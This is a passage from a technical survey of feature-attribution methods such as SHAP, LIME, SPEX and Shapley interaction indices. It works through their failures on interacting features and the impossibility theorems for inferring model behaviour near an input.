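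SHAP gives no such signal. A user can easily check only that the scores add up to the prediction minus the baseline output, and they always do, because the formula guarantees it. For parity over ten units, all ten scores are zero, and they add up to the correct total of zero. Kernel SHAP does run a regression, but it gives infinite weight to the full and empty masks, which forces the surrogate to be exact on those two masks however wrong it is on the others. When all ten units are needed, the SHAP scores imply an output of 0.5 for a copy that keeps five of them, but the true output is 0. Over uniform masks, their average squared error is 0.274, compared with 0.001 for always guessing the average output.

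A program could calculate that error from outputs it already has. It could also report how much each unit's contribution varies across orders, as Gosiewska and Biecek propose. In an additive model the contribution is the same in every order, so any variation points to an interaction. But they summarize the variation with the interquartile range, which covers only the middle half of the values. If a prediction needs all ten of its units, each unit contributes 1 in a tenth of the orders and 0 in the rest. The interquartile range is then 0 despite the interaction, which would be visible if the program reported the full range, from 0 to 1.

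*Shapley Residuals* provides a more exact warning. Kumar and colleagues list the change a unit makes in every possible context, find the closest list that an additive model could produce, and call the difference the unit's residual. The residual is zero only if the unit contributes the same amount in every context. In the model $x_1 + 2x_2x_3$, the residual is zero for $x_1$ and non-zero for $x_2$ and $x_3$. The residual for the pair $x_2$ and $x_3$ is also zero, so they interact only with each other.

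They tried it on a small decision tree that uses the light level and the hour to predict whether an office is occupied. For one record, with a light level of 320 at ten in the morning, learning the light level first raises the estimate from 0.24 to 0.40. Learning it after the hour lowers the estimate from 0.25 to 0.01. The SHAP score for light is the average of these changes, +0.16 and −0.24, which is −0.04. The large residual shows that light matters despite this small score.

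Exact residuals require the model's output for every set of units, which limits them to 20 or 30 columns. *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (2024) reports that they require too much computation to be practical for language models. Kumar and colleagues say nobody has yet tested whether people make better decisions when they see a residual next to a score.

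## Scoring combinations and groups instead of single parts

An additive explanation has no term for a joint effect, so the obvious remedy is to add one. Besides a score for "not" and a score for "bad", the explanation can have a score for the two words together. The trouble is that there are as many possible combinations as there are masks, and a useful explanation can include only a few of them. (In this section, $n$ is the number of units and $d$ is the size of the largest combination that gets a score.)

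### Two exact ways to write the table

Any value function on $n$ units equals a sum with one term per subset. In the Möbius form, the coefficient $m(T)$ counts only if the copy keeps all the units in $T$:

$$v(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S} m(T),\qquad m(T)=\sum_{R\subseteq T}(-1)^{|T|-|R|}\,v(R).$$

For two units, $m(\{A,B\})$ is the interaction $I$ from the previous section.

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) uses the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" as its running example. In a toy version, a classifier outputs 1 for praise, −1 for criticism and 0 for neither, and only three words affect its output. "Impress" counts as praise, "never" and "fails" each reverse the sign, and without "impress" the output is 0.

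| Words kept | $v$ | $m$ |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| never | 0 | 0 |
| fails | 0 | 0 |
| impress | 1 | 1 |
| never, fails | 0 | 0 |
| never, impress | −1 | −2 |
| fails, impress | −1 | −2 |
| all three | 1 | 4 |

For "never" and "impress", the coefficient is $-1-0-1+0=-2$. The coefficients for the smaller combinations add up to $1-2-2=-3$, and the output for all three words is 1, so the coefficient for all three must be 4. "Impress" adds 1, each negation subtracts 2 when it appears with "impress", and having all three words adds another 4.

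Shapley's formula divides each coefficient equally among the units in its subset. "Never" and "fails" each get $-2/2+4/3=1/3$, and "impress" gets $1-1-1+4/3=1/3$, so a reader would take "fails" for a word of praise. Kang and colleagues found that single-unit methods also give positive scores to both "never" and "fails" on a real classifier.

The Fourier form uses parities instead:

$$v(S)=\sum_{T}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}F(T),\qquad F(T)=\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{S}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}\,v(S).$$

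The factor $(-1)^{|S\cap T|}$ is 1 if the copy keeps an even number of the units in $T$ and −1 if it keeps an odd number. The toy review needs only two terms, $\tfrac12$ for {never, fails} and $-\tfrac12$ for all three words. They cancel when "impress" is missing and have the same sign when it is present. The formula $m(T)=(-2)^{|T|}\sum_{R\supseteq T}F(R)$ converts the coefficients $F$ into the coefficients $m$.

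The Fourier form is harder to read but easier to estimate. Its squared coefficients, except the one for the empty set, add up to the variance of the output over all masks, so each is the part of that variance its subset accounts for. In the toy review, the Fourier coefficient of every single word is zero, so a linear surrogate fitted on uniform masks would have three weights of zero and an $R^2$ of zero. Adding pairs raises $R^2$ to 50 per cent, and adding the triple raises it to 100 per cent.

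This form is also less sensitive to noise. If every output has an independent error with standard deviation $\sigma$, then $m(T)$, which adds and subtracts $2^{|T|}$ outputs, has an error of $2^{|T|/2}\sigma$. When $T$ contains ten units, that is $32\sigma$. $F(T)$ is an average over all $2^n$ outputs, so its error is only $\sigma/2^{n/2}$. According to Kang and colleagues, an earlier algorithm that searched for Möbius coefficients directly failed in practice because these coefficients amplify noise.

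### Interaction indices and their cost

Neither form reduces the number of values, since each replaces $2^n$ outputs with $2^n$ coefficients. Interaction indices reduce it by scoring only sets of up to $d$ units. Faith-Shap adds a term for every such set to Kernel SHAP's regression and keeps the Shapley weighting. Faith-Banzhaf fits the same terms but weights all masks equally. The Shapley–Taylor index keeps the Möbius coefficients of sets with fewer than $d$ units and divides the coefficient of each larger set among its subsets of size $d$.

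So higher-order scores also require a choice about where to put the remainder. With $d=2$, the Shapley–Taylor index for the toy review gives 1 to "impress", $4/3$ to the pair "never" and "fails", and $-2/3$ to each pair that contains "impress". The $4/3$ reveals the double negative. But for a copy that keeps only "fails" and "impress", the scores add up to $1-2/3=1/3$, while the true output is −1.

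The number of sets of up to $d$ units grows roughly as $n^d/d!$, where $n$ is the number of units in the input. Twenty units have 1,350 sets of up to three. A thousand units have about 167 million, and more than 8 trillion sets of up to five. In their experiments, Kang and colleagues could feasibly fit quadruples for inputs of up to 15 units, triples up to 31 and pairs up to 63, whereas a film review can easily have 500 words.

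### How SPEX searches a thousand units

SPEX, short for Spectral Explainer, avoids listing the sets. It assumes that only a few Fourier coefficients are large and that they belong to small sets, and it chooses its masks so that those sets can be worked out from the outputs:

1. Draw eight random patterns of units and query the model on all $2^8=256$ masks that combinations of them produce. The Fourier transform of these outputs has 256 entries. Each entry is a bucket that contains the sum of many coefficients $F(T)$, because this block of masks can't tell those sets apart. If only a hundred or so coefficients are large, many buckets contain just one. SPEX uses three such blocks, each with its own random patterns.
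2. Repeat each block with a fixed group of units flipped, so that every mask keeps those it had removed and removes those it had kept. The flip changes the sign of $F(T)$ if the group contains an odd number of the units in $T$. Flipping "never" alone reverses the coefficient of {never, fails}, while flipping both words leaves it as it was.
3. Read the set from the signs. Over many flips, a large coefficient leaves a sequence of pluses and minuses that identifies its set. The flips come from a BCH code, an error-correcting code once standard in digital communications, so the decoder can tolerate some wrong signs. About $5\log_2 n$ flips are enough.
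4. Subtract each coefficient from every bucket that contains it. This may leave another coefficient alone in its bucket, so the decoder tries again, and it stops when it finds nothing new.
5. Add up the recovered terms. This sum is the surrogate, and formulas like the one above convert it into Shapley values or any of the interaction indices.

The number of queries SPEX makes grows with the logarithm of the input length. It used about 21,500 queries for inputs of 12 to 36 units and 43,000 for inputs of 974 to 1,992 units.

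Kang and colleagues tested it on three kinds of text. The first set was 160 film reviews, with words as units, classified by DistilBERT, a small language model. HotpotQA asks questions whose answers require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and there the units were sentences. DROP asks questions that require adding, counting or sorting, with words as units. Llama 3.2, in its version with 3 billion parameters, answered both sets of questions, and the value function measured how probable its original answer remained after masking. These are some of the average $R^2$ values, each measured on 10,000 new random masks per input:

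| Dataset | Units | Best single-unit method | Best index that lists all pairs | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 32–63 words | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | not feasible | 0.71 |
| DROP | 32–63 words | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| DROP | 512–1,023 words | 0.48 | not feasible | 0.55 |
| HotpotQA | 32–63 sentences | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | not feasible | 0.63 |

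SPEX reportedly improved on single-unit scores by up to 20 per cent on long inputs. It also used fewer numbers, averaging 82 coefficients for the longest reviews. The best single-unit methods were LIME and Banzhaf values, which come from an unweighted regression. SHAP did far worse, with an $R^2$ of about −17 on the longest reviews, so its squared error was about 18 times that of always guessing the average output. SHAP scores have to be exact only for the full and empty masks.

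In one HotpotQA example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction recovered was among exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary to answer the question. This is some evidence that the recovered sets are reliable about the label, but the annotators marked what a person needs, which may differ from what the model used.

Kang and colleagues obtained better evidence about a model from a modified trolley problem, in which the trolley is heading away from the five people and pulling the lever achieves nothing. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, got it wrong 92 per cent of the time. SHAP attributed the errors to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar wording of the original problem. For Llama 3.2,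 SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the puzzle's last sentence, a remark about not having stretched. Deleting that sentence raised the model's accuracy from 11.8 to 20.8 per cent.

The sign of an interaction can also show that evidence is distributed across parts of the input. When a vision-language model described a photograph as a dog playing with a basketball, the interaction between the dog and the ball was positive. Interactions between parts of the dog were negative, as they were for the two school buses.

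### Fewer queries with ProxySPEX

Tens of thousands of queries are too many to explain one answer from a large model. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduce the number about tenfold by assuming that interactions are hierarchical, meaning that if a set has a large coefficient, its subsets usually do too. They tested this assumption on 20 inputs from each of two tasks, film reviews and image captions. They ran SPEX until its surrogate had an $R^2$ above 0.9, took the sets with the largest coefficients, and removed one unit at a time from each. More than 80 per cent of the resulting smaller sets were also among those with the largest coefficients.

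Gradient-boosted trees suit this structure because each tree builds a combination by adding one unit at a time. The trees are small and trained in sequence, each to correct the errors of those before it. ProxySPEX queries the model on random masks, trains boosted trees to predict the outputs, and converts the trees exactly into Fourier coefficients. About 200 coefficients preserve the fidelity of the full set. The largest budget in the experiments was $8n\log_2 n$ queries for an input of $n$ units, or about 5,300 queries for 100 units.

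On film reviews, HotpotQA, DROP and captioned photographs, ProxySPEX had roughly 15 to 25 per cent higher fidelity than a sparse linear surrogate. It kept improving with more queries after the linear surrogate had stopped. Training the trees also takes time, so the speed-up was less than tenfold. ProxySPEX was about three times as fast as SPEX for DistilBERT and five times as fast for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions.

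The open models in these experiments have at most 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and GPT-4o mini appears only in the trolley puzzle. The number of queries depends on the input, not the model's size, so the method could run on a larger model, though each query would take more compute. These experiments don't establish whether a few small interactions also account for a larger model's outputs.

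### Causes with no short list

The results above give some reason to doubt the assumption that only a few interactions matter and that each involves few parts. On DROP, where the questions call for counting and sorting, SPEX left between a third and a half of the variation unexplained. Some of that may be estimation error, and some may come from larger combinations. The test for hierarchy couldn't have found those combinations, because it started from sets that SPEX had recovered. SPEX is guaranteed to decode a set only if the set's size plus the number of wrong signs is at most five, and raising this limit takes proportionally more queries.

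A parity over ten units therefore cannot be recovered this way, although its Fourier form has only two terms, a constant and one for the full set. ProxySPEX has trouble with it for a different reason: no smaller set has any effect, so a tree has no basis for choosing its first split. The search for an anchor has the same problem with its first condition. Butler and colleagues confirmed that boosted trees do poorly on artificial functions made of ten random parities over five units each.

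Whether a cause has a short description depends on the form. The number of non-zero terms can be worked out for simple cases:

| Model of $n$ units | Möbius terms | Fourier terms |
|---|---|---|
| Each unit adds its own amount | $n$ | $n+1$ |
| All units needed | 1 | $2^n$ |
| Any one unit is enough | $2^n-1$ | $2^n$ |
| Parity | $2^n-1$ | 2 |
| Majority of units present ($n$ odd) | $2^{n-1}$ | $2^{n-1}+1$ |

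In the Möbius form, parity over ten units needs 1,023 terms, and the largest coefficient by magnitude is −512, even though the output is never above 1. The rule "any one is enough" needs many terms in both the Fourier and Möbius forms, but only one in a third form, where each term represents whether at least one unit in a given set is present. Butler and colleagues give the formula for converting Fourier coefficients into this third form.

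A majority vote can be described completely as "most of the units are present", yet it needs many terms in both columns, and truncating the expansion doesn't help much. With 101 units, the single-unit Fourier terms account for 64 per cent of the variation. Adding all 166,650 triples raises this to 75 per cent, and adding all 79 million sets of five raises it to 80. Each triple accounts for less than a millionth of the variation, so a search for a few large terms will find only the single units.

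The number of terms also depends on which output is explained. If the value function is the mean itself, the earlier mean-brightness model is a plain sum over its sixteen patches. If the value function is the label "bright", and an even image needs eight patches to keep that label, the Möbius form has 39,203 terms. Explaining the score before the threshold is applied, as Kang and colleagues do for film reviews, keeps the explanation short in such cases. No form can show the effect of a property that the masks never varied, such as the fading sepia tint.

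### What groups can do that single features can't

You, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Sum-of-Parts*, approach the problem through a family of models whose predictions are sums of contributions from parts of the input. Some of these models have one contribution per feature, and others have one per group of features. To compare them, they define the deletion error of a set $S$ as the gap between the real drop in output when $S$ is removed and the drop that the contributions $\alpha_i$ imply:

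$$\Big|\,f(x)-f(x_{\neg S})-\sum_{i\in S}\alpha_i\Big|.$$

They then add this up over all $2^n$ sets and look for the contributions with the lowest total. What they prove is that a linear program gives a valid lower bound on that total. They computed the bound for products of 2 to 20 features, fitted an exponential curve to the results, and state the exponential growth as a conjecture. (They describe the features in such a product as correlated, but the theorem is about features that interact in the function, whether or not they vary together in the data.)

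For a product of ones, which is the "all needed" model, a short calculation settles the conjecture when $n$ is even. The features are interchangeable, so equal contributions are among the best choices, and the best equal value is $2/n$. The total error is then exactly

$$\binom{n}{n/2}-1 .$$

At $n=20$ the total error is 184,755, close to the fitted curve. The total grows exponentially, but so does the number of sets, and the average error per set falls from 0.18 for 20 features to 0.08 for 100. The total therefore makes the problem seem to get worse with every added feature, even though the average improves slightly. The errors for small removals are the ones that would mislead a reader. With 20 features, the best contributions imply that removing one feature lowers the output by 0.1, but removing it actually lowers the output by 1.

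A similar result for insertion, where features are added to an empty input, is less informative. A single product is easy to explain by that measure, because giving every feature a contribution of zero is correct for every set except the full one. You et al. therefore use a sum of two overlapping products and again fit an exponential curve. But with 18 features, contributions of zero still have a total error of only 128 over 262,144 sets, so an explanation can score well on this measure while containing no information.

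They also prove that if the function is a polynomial with $m$ terms, $m$ groups are enough to reduce insertion and deletion error to zero. The proof gives each term its own group, which contributes only when all its members are present, as in the Möbius form. The guarantee therefore has the same limit as that form, since a majority vote over 21 units would need about a million groups.

The method itself has three parts:

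1. A trained module proposes up to 20 groups for each input, each containing a fifth of the features.
2. The original model, unchanged, makes a prediction from each group alone, with everything else set to zero.
3. A second trained module assigns weights to the groups, many of them zero, and the final prediction is the weighted sum.

The weights and group predictions add up to the output exactly, so the explanation is always faithful to the model that produced it. But that is a new model, so the explanation may not apply to the original one, as with networks retrained on masked images. On ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with outlined objects, the new model was wrong on 26.7 per cent of images, compared with 9.7 per cent for the original network. When the original network was given only the fifth of each image that SHAP scored highest, its error was 30.6 per cent. The learned groups are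 therefore better than SHAP's selection, but they recover only a small part of the lost accuracy. Each group's prediction also still comes from a black box, so the explanation would again show the same group for "pointy nose" and "big nose".

The groups matched objects well. Their average overlap with the outlined object was 0.63, where 1 is a perfect match, and the best competing method reached 0.51. On the reading-comprehension data, the new model did badly on the usual test, which deletes the most important parts and measures how far the output falls. You et al. attribute this to groups that compensate for each other, and argue that the test favours models that rely on a few features. They are right about the test, and the same objection applies to any deletion test on a prediction whose evidence is spread across the input.

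They also worked with cosmologists on a case where the target is a property of the whole input. The inputs are simulated maps of matter in the universe, and the network estimates $\Omega_m$, the average density of matter, and $\sigma_8$, which describes how unevenly it is spread. Groups in voids, the emptier regions, had an average weight of 50.7 per cent in predictions of $\Omega_m$ and 41.5 per cent in predictions of $\sigma_8$, compared with 34.0 and 28.5 per cent for groups in dense clusters. Many voids had all the weight in a prediction, which agrees with earlier work that found that voids are the most important feature in maps with little noise.

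That agreement is encouraging, but the new model had a squared error of 0.025, against 0.009 for the original, so the weights describe a considerably worse estimator. The labels are also loose, since You and colleagues counted a group as a cluster if more than 1.5 per cent of its pixels were very bright. And a cosmologist who knows that the network gave weight to voids still doesn't know what it measured there, which could be their size, depth or number.

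### Separating what a unit does alone from what it does in context

A more modest proposal keeps one entry per unit but makes it say more. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, compares four outputs for each column of a table: the full input, the input with that column replaced, a background row, and the background row with only that column taken from the input. Averaged over many background rows, they give three effects:

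- $a$, the effect of adding the column to a background row;
- $b$, the effect of restoring it when all the other columns are in place;
- $c$, the effect of all the other columns without it.

The difference $b-a$ is the column's interaction with everything else taken together. Rules based on these numbers then assign the column one of six labels. A column is inactive if its effect is negligible, standalone if its effect is the same alone as in context, amplified if the context strengthens its effect, and reversed if the context reverses it. If the effect is weaker in context, the column is redundant when the other columns supply much of the missing effect and gated when they don't.

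Applied to the three two-unit models that SHAP couldn't distinguish, and to the admissions model in which a woman's gender had a SHAP score of zero, the rules give:

| Model | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed | 0 | 1 | 0 | amplified |
| Either suffices | 1 | 0 | 1 | redundant |
| Each adds one half | ½ | ½ | ½ | standalone |
| Admissions, gender | 1 | −1 | 1 | reversed |

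An auditor who saw "reversed" next to gender would at least know to look further.

The labels also separate cases that ordinary interaction scores can't. Suppose two columns have values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Their interaction is −0.25 both when a model needs either to be above ½ and both are, and when a model needs both to be above ½ and only one is. Oh labels a column that passes as redundant in the first model and gated in the second. On models trained on artificial data, rules that used only the sign and size of interaction scores never told these cases apart, while Oh's method identified each about three-quarters of the time. Applying Oh's rules to Shapley interaction scores worked about as well, so the improvement comes from comparing effects, not from estimating them better. Oh's method was slightly worse than dedicated indices at finding which pairs interact.

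In real tables, 45 to 57 per cent of pairs of entries with nearly equal SHAP values had different labels. This matters, for example, in a model of medical insurance costs where smoking greatly raised the estimate by itself, and its interaction with the other columns changed sign at a body-mass index of 30. A single score for smoking would mix the two effects.

Treating everything else as one block can miss interactions, because those inside the block can cancel. In the toy review, "impress" has an effect of 1 both alone and when "never" and "fails" are both present, so it is labeled "standalone". But when only one of those words is present, adding "impress" lowers the output by 1. For parity over eleven units, every unit also has the same effect alone as in full context, so all eleven would look as independent as the terms of a sum.

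The terms and signs aren't standard either. *Beyond feature attribution* (Oh, 2026) uses "main effect" for the drop in output when a feature is removed in context, which is $b$, not $a$. Its formula for the interaction of a pair therefore has the opposite sign to $I$. "Both needed" gets −1, which would count as suppressive under the paper's guide to signs, and "either suffices" gets +1, which would count as synergistic.

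### Reading a list of interactions

More accurate scores don't help a reader who can't interpret them. Kang and colleagues warn that going through interactions by hand can be slow, and Butler and colleagues concede that interactions are harder to interpret than single scores. Neither group asked people to predict a model's output from a list of interactions, so the gains in fidelity are evidence that the scores reflect the model more reliably, but not that readers can reliably understand the model from them.

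These explanations are probably hard for people to understand. A surrogate with 200 terms is too long to keep in mind, and even a single Fourier term is hard to interpret. "Add ½ if an even number of 'never' and 'fails' are present, and subtract ½ otherwise" is correct, but few people would recognise a double negative in it. The Möbius form is easier to put into words, but one Fourier term over five units contributes to 32 Möbius terms, which often largely offset each other. In the toy review, the coefficients 1, −2, −2 and 4 make sense only together. Someone who saw just the largest would conclude that the full phrase scores four times as high as "impress", when the output is 1 for both.

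A program can use the list more easily than a person can. Butler and colleagues use an optimiser to find the $r$ units whose joint removal would, according to the surrogate, change the output most. The user sees only those units and can check the predicted effect with one more query to the real model. Across their datasets, removing the units chosen with ProxySPEX changed the output over 20 per cent more than removing those chosen with a linear surrogate.

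## What a reader can infer from the scores: the impossibility results

A loan applicant who sees "income: +9" wants to know whether earning more would help her, and a doctor wants to know whether a slightly different blood test result would have changed the diagnosis. Both are asking how the model behaves near one particular input. They can't always learn this from a list of scores, even if every score is correct by its own definition, partly because LIME and SHAP also use the model's outputs for inputs that may be far from the one they explain.

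### How far from the input each method looks

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that eight methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and occlusion, approximate the black-box model around an input. The methods differ only in the neighbourhood they cover and in how they measure approximation error.

In LIME, the kernel width $\sigma$ sets the size of the neighbourhood. In SHAP, the size depends on the reference data, from which the program draws its baseline values. If the reference data describe a bank's past applicants, the explanation for someone who earns 70,000 depends partly on how the model treats people who earn 10,000.

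Amoukou and Brunel (2025), in *Regional Explanations*, found that both methods can credit columns that have no influence near the input, even when the columns are independent and the computation is exact. Their example is a model with a switch:

$$f(X) = \begin{cases} X_1 + X_2 & \text{if } X_6 \le 0,\\ X_3 + X_4 & \text{if } X_6 > 0. \end{cases}$$

Suppose every column is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and take an input with $x_1 = x_2 = 0.2$, $x_3 = x_4 = 0.8$ and $x_6 = -0.5$. The output is 0.4. Changing $X_3$ or $X_4$ doesn't affect the output as long as $X_6$ stays below zero.

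SHAP restores the columns in random order. Half the time, $X_3$ comes before $X_6$, so $X_6$ is still random in the copies and half of them use the other formula. Restoring $x_3 = 0.8$ then raises the average output by 0.4. If $X_3$ comes after $X_6$, restoring it changes nothing, so its score is the average of 0.4 and 0, which is 0.2. The same calculation gives $X_1$ a lower score, 0.15, although $X_1$ is one of the two columns in the formula that gives this output.

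For numerical columns, LIME can draw its copies from a bell curve of width $\sigma$ around the input instead of masking. With many copies and no penalty, its weight for $X_3$ is then exactly the share of copies in which $X_6$ is above zero.

| Column | Value | Slope at the input | LIME, $\sigma = 0.1$ | LIME, $\sigma = 1$ | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ and $X_2$, each | 0.2 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
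| $X_3$ and $X_4$, each | 0.8 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| $X_6$ | −0.5 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.42 | −0.30 |

(A LIME weight here is a change in output per unit of the column, while a SHAP score is a share of the output, so only the pattern is comparable.)

The narrow LIME describes the neighbourhood perfectly but does not show that a larger change in $X_6$ would switch the formula. The wide one shows the switch but also assigns importance to the unused columns. The right width depends on what the reader wants to know, and Amoukou and Brunel add that it is hard to tune in practice, particularly with many columns.

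SHAP's scores can be defended on the grounds that they explain the difference between this output and the average one, and for that purpose it matters what $X_3$ would have added had $X_6$ been positive. A column that the model never uses still gets zero. Amoukou and Brunel draw a stronger conclusion from their general theorem, which covers models made of linear pieces on rectangular regions. They conclude that SHAP can credit columns that are irrelevant both locally and globally. But they count a column as globally important only if it helps to draw the boundaries between regions. By that definition $X_3$ is globally irrelevant, though the model uses it for half of all inputs. The example does show that a SHAP score doesn't describe the model's behaviour near the input, although the phrase "local explanation" suggests that it does.

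### Explaining regions instead of points

Amoukou and Brunel's own method, R-LOCO, looks for groups of inputs that the model treats alike:

1. For every row of a dataset and every column, measure how much worse the prediction gets when a model has to do without that column.
2. Group the rows that have similar lists of losses, whether or not their values are similar.
3. Average the losses in each group.
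4. Assign a new input to the group whose rows are closest to it, and report that group's averages as its explanation.

In the switch model, leaving out $X_1$ or $X_2$ makes predictions less accurate for rows with negative $X_6$, and leaving out $X_3$ or $X_4$ does the same for the other rows, so the grouping recovers the two formulas. Over 50 runs, 97 per cent of the columns that R-LOCO ranked in its top two were correct, compared with 53 per cent for LIME and 41 per cent for SHAP.

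The figure for SHAP is lower than the calculation above implies. A column in use gets three times the score of an unused column with the same value, so exact scores should be right about 80 per cent of the time, leaving aside $X_6$, as Amoukou and Brunel do. Something besides SHAP's definition must have lowered the result, perhaps the way the program estimated the scores.

R-LOCO did less well when the formulas contained products of two columns, getting 67 per cent right, against 44 per cent for both LIME and SHAP. When it was given the true regions, it got 94 per cent right. Amoukou and Brunel say that the method implicitly assumes a roughly additive model within each region, and they give a case where it fails. In $f = X_2 \cdot \mathrm{sgn}(X_1)$, the sign of $X_1$ determines whether increasing $X_2$ raises or lowers the output. Leaving out either column adds $X_2^2$ to the squared error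 whatever the sign of $X_1$, so the lists of losses are identical and the grouping can't separate the two regions. They suggest adding the signed errors to the lists. That would separate the regions here, but each column would still get a single score for an effect that the two columns produce jointly.

### Why a score doesn't show which way to move

The switch model needs two columns to interact. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that scores can fail without any interaction at all. Their theorem covers every method that satisfies two axioms:

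- *Completeness*: the scores add up to the output minus its average over the reference data.
- *Linearity*: if the model is a sum of functions of single columns, each column gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

SHAP satisfies both, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the network's gradients along a path from a baseline to the input. LIME doesn't, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

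With only one column, completeness leaves a single possible score:

$$\phi = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)].$$

This formula contains the output at $x$ and an average over everyone else, but not the slope. For example, suppose a bank scores applicants by income alone, and the reference data has five equally common incomes. The applicant earns 40,000.

| Model | 20,000 | 30,000 | 40,000 | 50,000 | 60,000 | Average | Her score |
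|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises near her income | 40 | 45 | 50 | 55 | 10 | 40 | +10 |
| Falls near her income | 10 | 55 | 50 | 45 | 40 | 40 | +10 |
| Flat near her income | 25 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 25 | 40 | +10 |
| Rises throughout | 40 | 45 | 50 | 55 | 60 | 50 | 0 |

If she earned 10,000 more, her output would rise by five points in the first model, fall by five in the second and stay the same in the third, but her explanation is "income: +10" in all three. Between 30,000 and 50,000, income has the same effect in the last model as in the first, yet her score there is 0. A reader who took that score to mean that income doesn't matter would be wrong, because each extra 10,000 in that range adds five points.

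Bilodeau and colleagues quote an example of this reading. Liu and colleagues (2021) studied cancer trials and took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the scores can't guarantee this conclusion, but they don't show that it was false.

To turn the example into a theorem, they treat the reader as someone running a statistical test. She has two hypotheses about the model near $x$, for instance that the output rises with income and that it falls. Let $\mathcal{F}_0$ be the set of models that fit the first and $\mathcal{F}_1$ the set that fit the second. A test $h$ is any rule that takes the scores and returns the probability of rejecting the first hypothesis. Its quality is its success rate in the worst case on each side:

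$$\mathrm{Spec}(h) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}_0}\big[1 - h(\phi(f))\big], \qquad \mathrm{Sens}(h) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}_1} h(\phi(f)).$$

A reader who ignores the scores and tosses a coin gets ½ and ½. One who always rejects gets 0 and 1. Guessing in any proportion gives a total of 1, and the theorem states that no test based on the scores can do better:

$$\mathrm{Spec}(h) + \mathrm{Sens}(h) \le 1.$$

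Both models in the table have a score of +10, so any rule the reader applies to the score returns the same probability $h(+10)$ for both. She is right about the rising model with probability $1 - h(+10)$ and about the falling model with probability $h(+10)$, and these add up to 1. We still need to show that such a pair always exists. We can construct each model by choosing any behaviour near $x$, then tilting the function outside the neighbourhood until the average reaches the required value. For several columns, we add up one such function per column, and linearity keeps their scores separate.

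This is possible under two assumptions. First, some of the reference data must lie outside the neighbourhood, because the model is tilted only there. Second, the class of possible models must include functions that behave as specified near $x$ and follow straight lines elsewhere. Neural networks of ordinary size with ReLU units (which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero) can represent such functions.

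Scoring combinations of columns would not help the reader, because these counterexamples are sums of one-column functions. None of the models in the table contains an interaction for an interaction index to measure.

### How often the inference fails

The theorem concerns the worst case, so it rules out a guarantee but doesn't imply that readers go wrong half the time. To see how often the score misleads, Bilodeau and colleagues look at a family of very simple models, $f(x) = ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. At $x = 1$, and with reference data for which the average of $X^n$ lies between ½ and 1, the sign of the score disagrees with the direction of the slope in between 25 and 50 per cent of the models. So the sign carries some information here, but hardly enough to rely on.

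They also ran experiments on trained networks. These matter more than the proof because training might never produce functions as contrived as the ones it uses. They used five tabular datasets, including credit approvals and the ages of abalone, and three datasets of small images. For each dataset they trained ten networks and explained 20 test examples. The two tasks were to say whether a higher or a lower value in one column would give the larger output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that column. They found the right answers by moving the column up and down by as much as 10 per cent of its range and recording the output.

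SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed near chance in almost all of these tests. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but on images every method was near chance.

The results for tables are strong evidence that ordinary training doesn't make SHAP reliable for questions about small changes. The image results are weaker evidence because the features were single pixels, and hardly anyone consults a heatmap to learn what slightly brightening one pixel would do. SHAP also had to estimate its scores by hiding whole groups of pixels. The tests don't apply to comparisons with the reference data. One such comparison, "Her output is 10 points above average", is true in the first three rows of the income table, and completeness guarantees it.

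### Looking nearby, and asking the model directly

One response is to keep Shapley's formula but replace the distant reference data. *VARSHAP* (Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues, 2025) does this and cites Bilodeau and colleagues' result as the reason. It fills in missing columns with random noise around the input's own values, and a setting $\alpha$ controls the spread of the noise as a multiple of each column's variance in the training data. It also replaces the average output with the output's variance, so $v(S)$ is the variance of the output while the columns outside $S$ vary, and a column's score is the change in that variance when the column's value becomes known.

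With little noise, VARSHAP correctly splits the credit in the switch model equally between $X_1$ and $X_2$ and gives none to $X_3$ and $X_4$. In the income example, suppose the noise covers 30,000, 40,000 and 50,000 with equal probability. The outputs then have a variance of 16.7 in both the rising and falling models and 0 in the flat one. VARSHAP can therefore distinguish a column that affects the output nearby from one that doesn't, which SHAP could not, but it doesn't show whether the output rises or falls as the column increases. Gajewski and colleagues prove that variance is the only measure of spread that meets their conditions, and the direction is lost because one of those conditions is that rises and falls count alike.

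The user also has to choose $\alpha$, much as LIME's user has to choose a kernel width. Because the method keeps Shapley's formula, it still divides a joint effect equally between two columns that matter only together.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a more direct approach, which is to define the question exactly and then run the model on inputs that answer it. The applicant wants to know what would happen at 50,000, and she can find out with one query. The result is 55, 45 or 50, depending on which of the three models is used, even though all three gave her the same score.

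For the question of whether a column matters at all nearby, they analyse a simple procedure. Try $n$ random values of the column within a distance $\delta$, and conclude that it matters if the output moves. Suppose the output changes by at most $L$ per unit of the column, and that only a change of at least $\varepsilon$ is worth detecting. The procedure never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with probability

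$$1 - \Big(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^{n}.$$

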